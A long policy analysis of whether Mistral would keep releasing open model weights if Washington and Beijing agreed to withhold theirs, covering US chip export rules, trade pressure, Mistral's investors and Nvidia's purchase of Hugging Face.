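Mistral doesn't publish the weights of all its models. It released Medium 3 in May 2025 as a closed model, available through its own service, cloud partners and private installations. Less than a year later it published the weights of Medium 3.5, and it now withholds the version of Large 4 built for penetration testing. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes the same mixture of open and proprietary models. Mistral evidently decides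 for each model whether openness will gain it more business than it loses.

Mistral also hosts models it did not train. Since August it has sold access to GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that outscores Mistral's Large 4 on general tests. Z.ai published the weights, so Mistral can run the model for European customers itself. This makes business sense, but it weakens the argument that Europe needs Mistral to train frontier models, because a European host for Chinese weights meets some customers' sovereignty needs.

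The German search engine Ecosia went further and replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones. Its chief executive said this halved the cost and improved overall performance. Mensch did not comment directly on Ecosia, but said Mistral does not need to win every benchmark and would concentrate on areas of high demand, according to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetés érkezett, Európa súlyos csapdába sétál* (2026). He also refused to ask customers to accept a higher price or lower quality for the sake of sovereignty. Ecosia's choice suggests that many would refuse. As long as Chinese developers keep publishing their models' weights, open weights alone are not enough reason to buy a Mistral model.

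### Washington's debate in July

In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the administration had not yet written detailed standards for either.

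OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that developers lose control of the weights they publish. OpenAI, which has published an open model, supported openness within a national framework it had not yet described. Critics, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Both companies would profit from limits on open models, which is a reason to examine their proposals closely, but Amodei is right about the loss of control.

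Even advocates of open weights conceded this risk in an open letter that 25 companies and organisations published on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. Nvidia had an obvious interest, since wider use of open models sells more chips.

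Two European developers, Mistral and the German image-model company Black Forest Labs, signed the letter. They were campaigning for American leadership even though rules that drove open development out of the United States might bring some of it to Europe. Mistral would lose competitors if Washington stopped American developers from publishing weights, but it would lose customers if Washington stopped American customers from using foreign weights. A rule aimed at Chinese models might easily be broad enough to cover French ones.

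A dispute over distillation made this more likely. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his office regarded Chinese distillation of American models as intellectual property theft. Advocates of open models feared that a policy based on this view could also restrict independently built models. Before selling Large 4 in the United States, Mistral might have to prove to American officials that it had trained the model from scratch. The letter's signatories defended distillation as a common technique and asked for narrow rules against unlawful copying.

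The debate led to no ban, but a withholding agreement would revive it. Once the US and Chinese governments had restrained their own developers, they would have little reason to let their citizens download equally capable models from Paris.

### Would Mistral still publish?

If an agreement ended new Chinese open-weight releases, companies like Ecosia might have to come back to Mistral as the last Chinese models aged, and Mistral could then charge more for licences, support and hosting. But Mistral would also lose the chance to host a successor to GLM-5.3.

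But scarcity would raise the value of the model whether or not Mistral published it. Airbus, a bank or a defence ministry wants a copy that nobody can switch off. Mistral can install one in the customer's data centre under a contract that forbids passing it on, as it offered to do with Medium 3. This gives the customer most of the protection of open weights. Public release mainly helps researchers, small companies, hobbyists, and users in countries where Mistral has no sales staff. These people would not sign a contract with Mistral, and few of them pay much.

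Mistral gains indirectly from publishing its models' weights. Outside developers find faults and build tools for the models, and some later introduce Mistral at large companies where they work. Publication also gives a smaller company attention it could not buy, and customers don't have to take its promises of independence on trust. These benefits are greatest when a developer is trying to catch up. If Mistral became the only supplier of the strongest models outside the closed American and Chinese services, it would need the publicity less.

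American customers are the clearest cost. About 40 percent of Mistral's revenue comes from clients in the United States and elsewhere outside Europe, according to Nolan. Suppose Washington responded to an open release by making it hard for American companies to deal with Mistral, and this cost the company half of that business, or 20 percent of its revenue. To recover, the rest would have to grow by

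0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 25 percent.

If Mistral lost all its non-European revenue, its European revenue would have to grow by 67 percent (0.40 ÷ 0.60) to make up the loss. Scarcity might produce that much growth over several years, but only growth that Mistral could not have had by selling private copies counts in favour of release.

Mistral also has to charge for its most expensive model because of training costs, debt and impatient investors. Its next flagship will probably use several times as many chips as Large 4, and it has borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris. Meta, which did more than anyone else in the West to popularise open weights, publishes some models and keeps its most advanced ones closed, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

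Liability is harder to estimate. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software only when the supplier is not acting commercially, and Mistral is plainly a commercial supplier. Someone injured in an attack that used a Mistral model would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which would be difficult if the attacker had removed the safeguards. Still, a company's lawyers will worry more about a model that the company can't correct after releasing it.

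On commercial grounds, Mistral would probably keep publishing weights below the release threshold and sell its strongest model to selected customers. It might publish that model once it had a better one to sell. Mistral kept Large 4 closed for three weeks, and could extend such a delay to a year without abandoning its principles. It is more likely to release the model in full immediately if it is still well behind and needs attention, or if its founders value openness enough to accept a loss. Mensch has built much of the company's reputation on openness, and customers would notice if he changed his mind.

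A publicly funded European laboratory could ignore most of this calculation, but its funders would then have a large say in whether it published.

### What Brussels, Berlin and Paris want

In her annual address to the European Parliament on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to gain the most value from it. She wanted to use AI in factories, hospitals, farming and defence, but said Europe needed its own capabilities for national security. A year earlier, the Commission had called European AI essential to the continent's independence, as Soares and Jahangir (2026) point out in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*. On her way into an EU summit in Dublin on 13 November, von der Leyen repeated the industrial argument, urging Europe to exploit the data from its strong manufacturing sector, according to B.T.'s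 *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026).

Her argument is reasonable if Europeans can always obtain good models from somebody, but Mensch disputed that assumption. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI, and that the head of the German translation company DeepL agreed that Europe needed its own models. In Berlin in early November, Mensch added that the Americans and the Chinese could restrict exports at any time. He was defending his company's market, but the June order supported his warning. A withholding agreement would make the problem worse, since Europeans could no longer turn to new Chinese weights when Washington cut them off.

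Von der Leyen had moved towards his view by the end of November. She conceded that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and said "we need to speed up here". She warned that if Europe relied on foreign AI, others would decide what it got, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. She pointed to seven planned AI gigafactories, large computing centres where companies could train advanced models in Europe.

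The German government had already gone further on 2 November, when it presented a plan to make Germany a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030 and to help establish at least three European frontier laboratories. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot had warned in August that Europe risked looking like a spectator that exported its skilled workers and paid dearly for American or Chinese AI, according to The National (2026). Barrot was talking about the technology, but Europe also looks like a spectator in the US–China talks, where Washington and Beijing could agree on a release threshold without consulting any European government.

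All these politicians want European control over AI, which does not require publishing model weights. Germany could fund three laboratories that install closed models in ministries and factories without ever releasing the weights. A government that fears dependence on Washington might even prefer this, because it would lose an advantage if its rivals could download the weights.

Von der Leyen has also asked for the most advanced AI development to slow down. In the September address she said models in development would enable hacking on an unprecedented scale and would soon be in the hands of adversaries. She adopted the industry's phrase "pace the frontier" and promised to invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She proposed working with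 Canada, Britain and others on evaluating and verifying models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed her directness but said Brussels still lacked clear red lines.

Her concern about adversaries is close to Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, and it is also a reason not to publish the weights of a model that is very good at hacking. European supporters of open weights accept limits too. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to use part of the EU's €2 trillion in annual public procurement to support European open-weight developers, but it also proposes release standards under which models shown to be safer could be released more openly and only vetted researchers would have access to the riskiest ones.

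Washington and Beijing could therefore attract the Commission by offering it a role in verifying their agreement and guaranteeing Europeans access to the closed models. In return, the Commission would press Mistral to keep its strongest weights private. After the June 2026 order, the Commission would have to consider whether it could rely on an American guarantee. The result might be a compromise in which European laboratories kept training frontier models with public support but supplied them only to customers they knew.

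## Nvidia chips and the 2025 US–EU trade statement: American pressure on training

If the EU and France refused such a compromise, the US could put pressure on Mistral through its chip supply. Mistral trains its models on chips designed by Nvidia in California and made in Taiwan, and American export law covers them wherever they go. In 2025 the US government twice set out terms on which Europeans could buy such chips, first in the AI Diffusion Rule in January and then in a joint statement with the EU in August.

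### Free access for ten EU states, caps for seventeen

The Diffusion Rule, which Washington announced in January 2025, controlled closed weights, but the larger part of it rationed chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but companies in 18 trusted places could generally go on buying without one. Ten of these were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 member states, including Poland (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *Navigating New US AI Controls*, 2025), each faced a national cap.

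The bureau set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A Grace Blackwell chip, the type Mistral used for Large 4, performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as

2,500 × 16 = 40,000 TPP.

Each capped country could install 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or just under 20,000 of these chips. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* gives an expert's estimate of nearly 50,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. A government could double its cap by giving Washington security assurances. A company that passed a security review received its own, much larger allowance, which rose to about 5 billion TPP per country in 2027.

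Buyers in the ten favoured states also had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the trusted group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a closed model above 10^26 FLOP. A French data centre would therefore have needed American permission to rent that much capacity to a Polish developer, even though both countries belong to the EU's single market.

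The Trump administration dropped these plans in May 2025, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The European Commission welcomed the decision. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should all be able to buy advanced American chips without limits (ABC News, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*).

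### The $40 billion promise

Three months later the EU accepted some security conditions in principle. In point 5 of the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements "in line with those of the United States" to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States said it would "endeavour to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place.

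The framework is not legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund (2025) explained, so its commitments can't be enforced. The two sides set 2028 as the end date for European energy purchases and investment in the United States, but gave no date for the chip purchases. The EU can't order private companies to buy from Nvidia. The obvious buyers would be the Commission's planned AI gigafactories and companies like Mistral.

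If a Grace Blackwell chip costs $40,000 with its share of the server, the promised sum would buy

$40 billion ÷ $40,000 = 1 million chips.

At two kilowatts each, the chips would draw two gigawatts. Mistral aims for one gigawatt by 2030, which would take half of the chips and cost about $20 billion. That is far more than the €3 billion it raised in September 2026, so Mistral may run short of money before the US government needs to stop it.

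The promise on security matters more for a European haven. American officials use "destinations of concern" mainly to mean China and other countries under arms embargoes. People there can obtain published weights, so Washington could argue that publishing a strong model trained on American chips was the kind of leak the EU had promised to prevent. The Commission could answer that the passage concerns chips and that the two sides never mentioned open models. Nobody has made either argument in public.

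By July 2026 the framework was taking effect. BusinessEurope and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed its implementation and the greater predictability it offered companies. The European legislation implementing it covered tariffs, but the chip purchase remained an intention. Progress had been slow partly because the European Parliament suspended its work on the deal in January, when Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland.

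### What the chip rules require in late 2026

The Commerce Department tried to replace the Diffusion Rule in early 2026. Its draft would have quickly approved shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a recent Grace Blackwell model. Buyers of more would have had to get prior authorisation, disclose their business activities and accept possible inspections by American officials. An organisation with 200,000 or more in one country would also have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The department dropped the draft in March. A few days earlier, it had called the Diffusion Rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", as Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports.

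The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is aimed at China. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 300 Grace Blackwell chips, to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule does not ban sales of American chips to data centres in allied countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Sales of any advanced chip to about 40 countries already needed a licence, and the rule added five more countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). France is not among them. Mistral can still buy as many Nvidia chips as it can pay for, provided it does not rent capacity above the 12 million TPP threshold to Chinese companies.

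This limit makes it harder for a Chinese developer to publish from Europe. The rule looks at where the ultimate parent company is based, so opening a subsidiary in Paris would not help. At 30 percent of their rated speed, 300 chips would take

10^25 ÷ (300 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.3) = 4.4 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 17 months, to reach the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. To use more chips without an American licence, the developer would have to move its headquarters and ownership out of China.

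### How exposed Mistral is

The table applies the two abandoned American schemes to Mistral's past and planned clusters. France was exempt from the Diffusion Rule's cap, so the column for that cap only illustrates what a hostile rule might do. The last column assumes the same 30 percent of rated speed and a release threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Mistral's chips | Share of the 790 million TPP cap | Treatment under the draft of early 2026 | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
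|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800, used for Large 4 | 19% | Prior authorisation, possible inspections | 406 days |
| 18,000, announced | 91% | Prior authorisation, possible inspections | 86 days |
| About 500,000, for one gigawatt | 25 times the cap | Investment in the United States, talks between governments | 3 days |

The middle row matters most. With 3,800 chips, Mistral would need more than a year to cross such a threshold, and the model would probably be out of date by the time it was finished. With 18,000, it could do so in three months, so an American export ban after those chips were delivered would not prevent Mistral from training one model of that size. The ban would stop Mistral from growing further, while American and Chinese developers continued to train larger models.

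Mistral will need American goodwill most during its expansion, because it will require nearly half a million more chips by 2030 and so can't ignore threats about future deliveries. If it were content with 18,000 chips, it could ignore those threats for a while.

### From slower licences to sanctions

Washington could apply pressure in several ways, listed here roughly from mild to severe. "Finished" means Mistral has trained the model but not yet published its weights.

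| Means | Finished model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Slower licences | Not stopped | Delayed if Mistral lacks chips |
| Caps on chips | Not stopped | Kept behind the frontier |
| Licence conditions on publication | Release forbidden if the conditions cover chips already used | Training allowed, open release forbidden |
| Control of chips made abroad with US technology | Not stopped | Harder to replace Nvidia's chips |
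| Loss of software support | Not stopped | Slowed, more so each year |
| Tariffs and fees on services | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Sanctions on the company | Not stopped, but the threat may deter release | New American chips cut off |

No export control can physically stop Mistral from uploading model weights it already has, but American officials could threaten its supply of chips for training the next model. They could tell Mistral that its next 10,000 chips depend on keeping the current weights closed. They would have to do so before Mistral published the weights, since afterwards they could only punish the company, mainly as a warning to others.

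**Licences and caps.** To slow chip deliveries to France, the Commerce Department would first have to require a licence for them. It could do so under the November rule, which lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the five new ones after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The department chose those five because it thought chips sent there were too likely to end up in China. That would be hard to argue about France, but Mistral's order might be delayed while French officials made their case.

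A cap could do more lasting damage. Under the Diffusion Rule, the bureau set the larger allowances for approved companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. A similar cap on France would be meant to keep Europe about a year behind. Mistral was probably five to ten months behind in October 2026, so the cap would lengthen its lag somewhat without ending European releases. The cap would matter most if a withholding agreement only delayed publication by a year.

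The most precise measure would be a licence that let Mistral buy chips if it promised not to publish any model trained on those chips that exceeded the release threshold. No American rule contains this condition, but the Commerce Department already attaches others to chip sales. When it eased sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, it required exporters to certify that buyers had adequate security and to identify certain remote users, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

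The November rule goes further, because it also covers chips after delivery. If a foreign data centre starts using its chips to provide restricted access, it needs new American authorisation, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Washington could write a similar rule on publishing models trained on chips that Mistral already owns.

It might even try to apply the existing text to open-weight models. According to Holland & Knight, the bureau's preamble extends the licence requirement to data centres whose customers are not Chinese but provide AI models to a Chinese company. A developer that posts weights publicly provides them to everyone, including Chinese companies. The bureau was presumably thinking of contractors and resellers, and applying the passage to a public download would be a bold reading. That reading would be a more direct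 threat to a European laboratory that rented American chips than to Mistral, which has its own data centres.

The legal basis for controlling use after export is uncertain. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and had supported a bill that would let it regulate this, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company that challenged the rule might win, but Nvidia would be unlikely to risk penalties by supplying it before a judgment.

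Mistral could look for a supplier outside the United States, but American law also covers many foreign chips made with American software or equipment. Washington used this power in 2020 to stop Taiwan's TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. Under the November rule, foundries anywhere need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status, according to Holland & Knight. Designers from most allied countries can qualify, so a European chip company can currently use TSMC. Washington could change who qualifies if Mistral used that company to get around an Nvidia ban.

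**Software support.** Nvidia's chips need the company's drivers and programming software, and engineers need replacements when parts fail. If Washington forbade Nvidia to provide either, Mistral's clusters would still run. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch that would let it turn them off remotely. Faults would gradually reduce capacity. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a 60-day run on 3,800 chips would have

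148 × (3,800 ÷ 16,384) × (60 ÷ 54) = 38 such faults.

Even if Mistral permanently lost a chip to each one, the cluster would shrink by only about 1 percent in that time and 6 percent in a year. Old software would be a bigger problem, because new training methods often depend on recent versions.

**Tariffs and fees.** Since January 2026, the United States has charged a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips intended for customers abroad. This raises Mistral's costs only if its chips pass through the United States on their way from Asia. In the joint statement, the United States said it would keep its tariffs on European semiconductors at or below 15 percent, and both sides promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Mistral exports almost no physical goods, so ordinary tariffs would barely affect it.

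Washington could hurt Mistral more by restricting its services. On 16 December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative accused the EU of discriminating against American service companies. In a post on X, it named Mistral, SAP, Siemens and Spotify among the European companies that enjoyed free access to the American market, and warned of fees or restrictions on foreign services. The dispute was about European regulation, not open weights, but American trade officials could target Mistral again over a model release.

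Tariffs on other European products would put political pressure on European governments. If Washington taxed French wine or German cars until Mistral withheld a model, winemakers and carmakers would complain to their governments about bearing the cost.

The Commerce Department could put Mistral on its Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence to send it American technology that doesn't otherwise need one. Treasury sanctions could go much further, freezing the company's American assets and forbidding Americans to do business with it. The November rule includes Entity List designations and import restrictions as possible responses to countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

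Such measures against a company from an allied country would be extreme, though the United States has sanctioned individual Europeans. In August 2025 it sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who then lost access to many American services and to those of European companies that feared American penalties. If sanctioned, Mistral would face the same problem with its banks and customers. It could still publish the weights of a model it had already trained, but it might not have the money to train another.

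### What Europe could do in return

Europe's strongest industrial asset is ASML. The Dutch company, a Mistral shareholder, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If Washington cut off Mistral, the Dutch government could in principle stop exports of these machines or their parts.

The record suggests that pressure has mostly gone the other way. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government withheld a licence for ASML to ship its most advanced machine to China. In 2024 it extended its 2023 licence requirements to two more models of ASML machine that Washington had already placed under its own controls.

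A Dutch embargo would also hit TSMC and its customers first. TSMC uses ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips, including those Mistral uses, so Europe would be cutting its own supply. Existing machines would keep running for some time. ASML also depends on American components, including light sources from its plant in San Diego. The threat is credible as an answer to a general American attack on European industry, but much less so as a defence of one company's right to publish weights.

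The EU could instead restrict American companies' access to its market. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU can then respond with tariffs or limits on services, investment, public contracts and intellectual property rights. American cloud and AI companies earn a great deal in Europe, so these measures could cost them far more than Mistral's release would.

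The procedure is slow, however, while Washington could delay a chip shipment in a day. The Commission has up to four months to examine a case. Member states then normally have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place, and the EU must usually try negotiation before it retaliates. A qualified majority requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, and several governments might prefer that Mistral keep its model closed.

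Pressure through chip licences would also be harder to challenge legally than a tariff threat. If Washington threatened tariffs unless France restricted a release, it would clearly be trying to change French policy. But if it only attached a condition to Mistral's chip licence and asked nothing of the French government, American lawyers could call it an ordinary security control on a private buyer. The Commission might still see coercion, but it would find it harder to convince the member states.

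In January 2026, during the Greenland dispute, President Macron called for the EU to use the instrument. Trump dropped his tariff threat within days, before the EU had used it. The possibility of retaliation may have helped, along with falling markets and NATO diplomacy. But European governments were then defending the territory of a member state, and would probably be less united over model weights.

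### Would Nvidia and Washington hold firm?

Nvidia would oppose a broad ban because it wants to sell chips. SIA (2025), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, criticized the Diffusion Rule's country quotas as poorly calibrated and a risk to American leadership. Such complaints helped end the rule. The EU's plan to spend $40 billion on chips gives Nvidia another reason to keep the whole European market open.

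Nvidia has less reason to defend one customer. Mistral's 18,000 chips would bring in about $720 million at the price assumed above, which is less than 2 percent of the European total. If Washington banned sales to Mistral alone, other Europeans might buy the same chips. Nvidia has also invested in Mistral, but it would hardly risk its export licences to protect that stake.

Washington's record gives Europeans some reason to doubt its threats. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule and the draft of early 2026. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, it suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Officials also disagreed about the November 2026 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of stating that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the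 rule's drafting.

But Washington mostly backed down when its measures hurt large American companies or when China could retaliate. A narrow measure against Mistral would do little harm to Nvidia, and the EU retaliates more slowly than China. American officials would also have a stronger motive than usual, because the American developers they had persuaded to stop publishing weights would complain loudly if a French competitor published models trained on American chips. A targeted licence condition therefore seems the most likely form of serious pressure, and Europe would find it the hardest to answer.

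### Why Chinese chips would not be a way out

Opponents of American chip controls often warn that the controls drive buyers to China. Nvidia and its competitor AMD made this argument against the Diffusion Rule, according to ABC News. A withholding agreement would weaken the argument, because a European developer that lost its Nvidia supply for publishing weights would have to turn to China for chips, and China would have promised to stop the same releases.

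Chinese chips are already a risky choice. American guidance of May 2025 amounted to a ban on using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips, even for companies outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. The Commerce Department presumes that these chips were made or moved in breach of American export law, which generally prohibits dealing in such goods. Mistral could buy them to help it survive American sanctions, but the purchase might itself lead to sanctions.

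It would also need a lot of them. Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips reaches about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 780 trillion per chip. To match the rated speed of the cluster that trained Large 4, Mistral would need

3,800 × 2,500 ÷ 780 = about 12,000 chips.

Huawei's chips would use more electricity than Nvidia's, and Mistral's engineers would have to rewrite much of their training software. Chinese developers want the same chips, so Huawei has few to spare for Europe. Later Huawei chips should narrow the gap in speed with Nvidia's, but they would not change Beijing's obligations under a US–China agreement.

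Those obligations would depend on the agreement's text. If it only restrained Chinese developers, Huawei could legally sell chips to Mistral, and Beijing might welcome a new customer for its chip industry. If China had also promised not to help others exceed the threshold, it would have to block the sale or violate the agreement. A shipment of 12,000 chips to a well-known French company would be difficult to hide from American intelligence.

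Beijing would have its own reasons to refuse to supply Europe with chips. It would have asked companies like DeepSeek to give up the users and influence that open models bring them, and would not want a French company to take both. It might also have the same concerns about misuse of strong models that led it to sign the agreement. But if relations with Washington worsened, Beijing could offer Europe chips as an easy way to put pressure on the United States. A developer can't safely plan a two-month training run, let alone a data centre, around that possibility.

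China could also put pressure on Europe. It dominates the processing of rare earths, which European manufacturers need for electric motors and many other products, and its export restrictions in 2025 forced some European car suppliers to halt production. In the joint statement, the United States and the EU agreed to cooperate against such restrictions by other countries, but Europe could expect little American help if China used them to stop a European release that the United States also opposed.

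## Mistral's shareholders and Hugging Face: American pressure on ownership and distribution

Chip controls would mainly slow Mistral's next model. To interfere with a model it has already trained, American officials could put pressure on its investors, several of whom are American, or on Hugging Face, the American site where Mistral publishes its weights.

### Who owns Mistral

American venture-capital funds led Mistral's first three funding rounds. Industrial companies from the Netherlands and South Korea led the next two.

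| Date | Raised | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (United States) | About €240 million |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (United States) | About €2 billion |
| June 2024 | €600 million, part of it debt | General Catalyst (United States) | About €6 billion |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) | €11.7 billion |
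| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) | More than €21 billion |

The three American funds and Nvidia invested again in a 2025 round. ASML paid €1.3 billion in that round for 11 percent of Mistral, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). ASML also received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which is advisory.

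Samsung led the 2026 round with PSG Equity, an American firm that already held shares, and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The Swedish firm EQT manages the fund, and the fund's backers include the European Commission, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*. The Commission therefore has an indirect financial interest in a company whose models it may have to restrict under the AI Act.

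If the €21 billion valuation includes the new money, all the investors in the 2026 round together bought

3 ÷ 21 = 14 percent

of Mistral. ASML's 11 percent would have shrunk to about 9.4 percent, though ASML also bought some of the new shares. Neither ASML nor Samsung is likely to be anywhere near a majority.

Reports of the round omit how much Samsung paid and whether it received votes or a board seat. The current stakes of Nvidia and the American funds are not public either. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a type of French company that can largely write its own rules on voting and appointments. It has to file its articles of association in a public register, but its shareholders can keep their agreements with each other private, so outsiders can't tell whether any investor has a veto that might cover a model's release.

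### What investors can do

Investors in young companies usually negotiate vetoes over a few large decisions, such as issuing shares or selling the business, but not normally over publishing a model. An investor could argue that giving away a flagship model's weights transfers valuable intellectual property, which such agreements sometimes restrict. But Mistral's investors could hardly claim to be surprised, because the company has published weights since 2023, and Kobie (2026), in *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*, describes developing open-weight systems as one of the purposes of the latest round.

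Mistral's shareholders also can't take back the money they have invested. A fund that disapproves can sell its shares, but Mistral keeps the cash. Investors have the most influence when the company needs more money, and Mistral will need much more. It has committed €1.2 billion to a data centre in Sweden, according to The Straits Times. The chips alone for its one-gigawatt plan would cost about $20 billion, nearly six times what it raised in September. Some of that money could come from revenue or loans, but the company will still need the support of some large investors.

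Lenders could put a different kind of pressure on Mistral, which borrowed $830 million in 2026 for its data centre near Paris. Large loan agreements normally let the banks demand repayment if the borrower is sanctioned, and dollar payments usually pass through American banks. Mistral could repay the whole loan with about a quarter of what it raised in September, so this debt leaves it less exposed than its need for future loans.

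### What Washington can do through them

The US government has no shareholder vote in Mistral, but it could forbid American investors to buy more shares. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from most investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a level that Mistral's Large 4 probably exceeds. The rules do not apply to France. Even if Washington extended them, American funds could keep their existing shares, because the rules mainly restrict new investments.

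Losing American money would hurt Mistral less now than in 2023, when it had few other backers. European governments and industrial companies might replace some of that money, and a European fund backed by the Commission has already helped lead one round. But the American funds bring contacts and experience, and other investors would see a ban as a warning that Mistral might lose its American customers too.

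Samsung and ASML may be easier to influence than the American funds. Samsung has been building a large chip factory in Texas with American subsidies and has needed American permission to send equipment to its memory-chip plant in China. ASML depends on American parts. An American official could raise Mistral's plans with either company without issuing an order, and the public might never hear of the conversation. Neither company seems able to stop a release alone, but both are also customers or partners of Mistral, so they could delay a contract.

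A friendly American company could try to buy Mistral and then close its models. This would be hard if the French government objected, because it screens foreign takeovers of AI companies. An investor from outside the EU needs its approval even to hold more than 25 percent of the votes in an unlisted AI company such as Mistral.

Pressure on investors is therefore a weak way to stop a particular release but a stronger way to influence Mistral's policy over several years. Even without that pressure, investors may push Mistral towards closed models for commercial reasons.

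### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in 2016, but the company is based in New York, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*. The site has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models, according to Nvidia.

Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion to persuade employees to stay. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, subject to approval by regulators. The deal was still pending around the start of December, when Jeff Boudier, a Hugging Face manager, said in Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA* that nothing would change for users. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring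 about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

In late 2025, Hugging Face reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia because it did not want a dominant investor influencing its decisions (TechRepublic, *Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face Bet*).

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) lists four promises, including that people can keep uploading and downloading whichever models they choose. Three of the four also appear in Nvidia's filing with the American securities regulator. Huang resigned in November, and his successor will have to decide how far to honour those promises. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responded that his company would fight for open-source AI "harder than ever", according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for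 open-source AI?* (2026).

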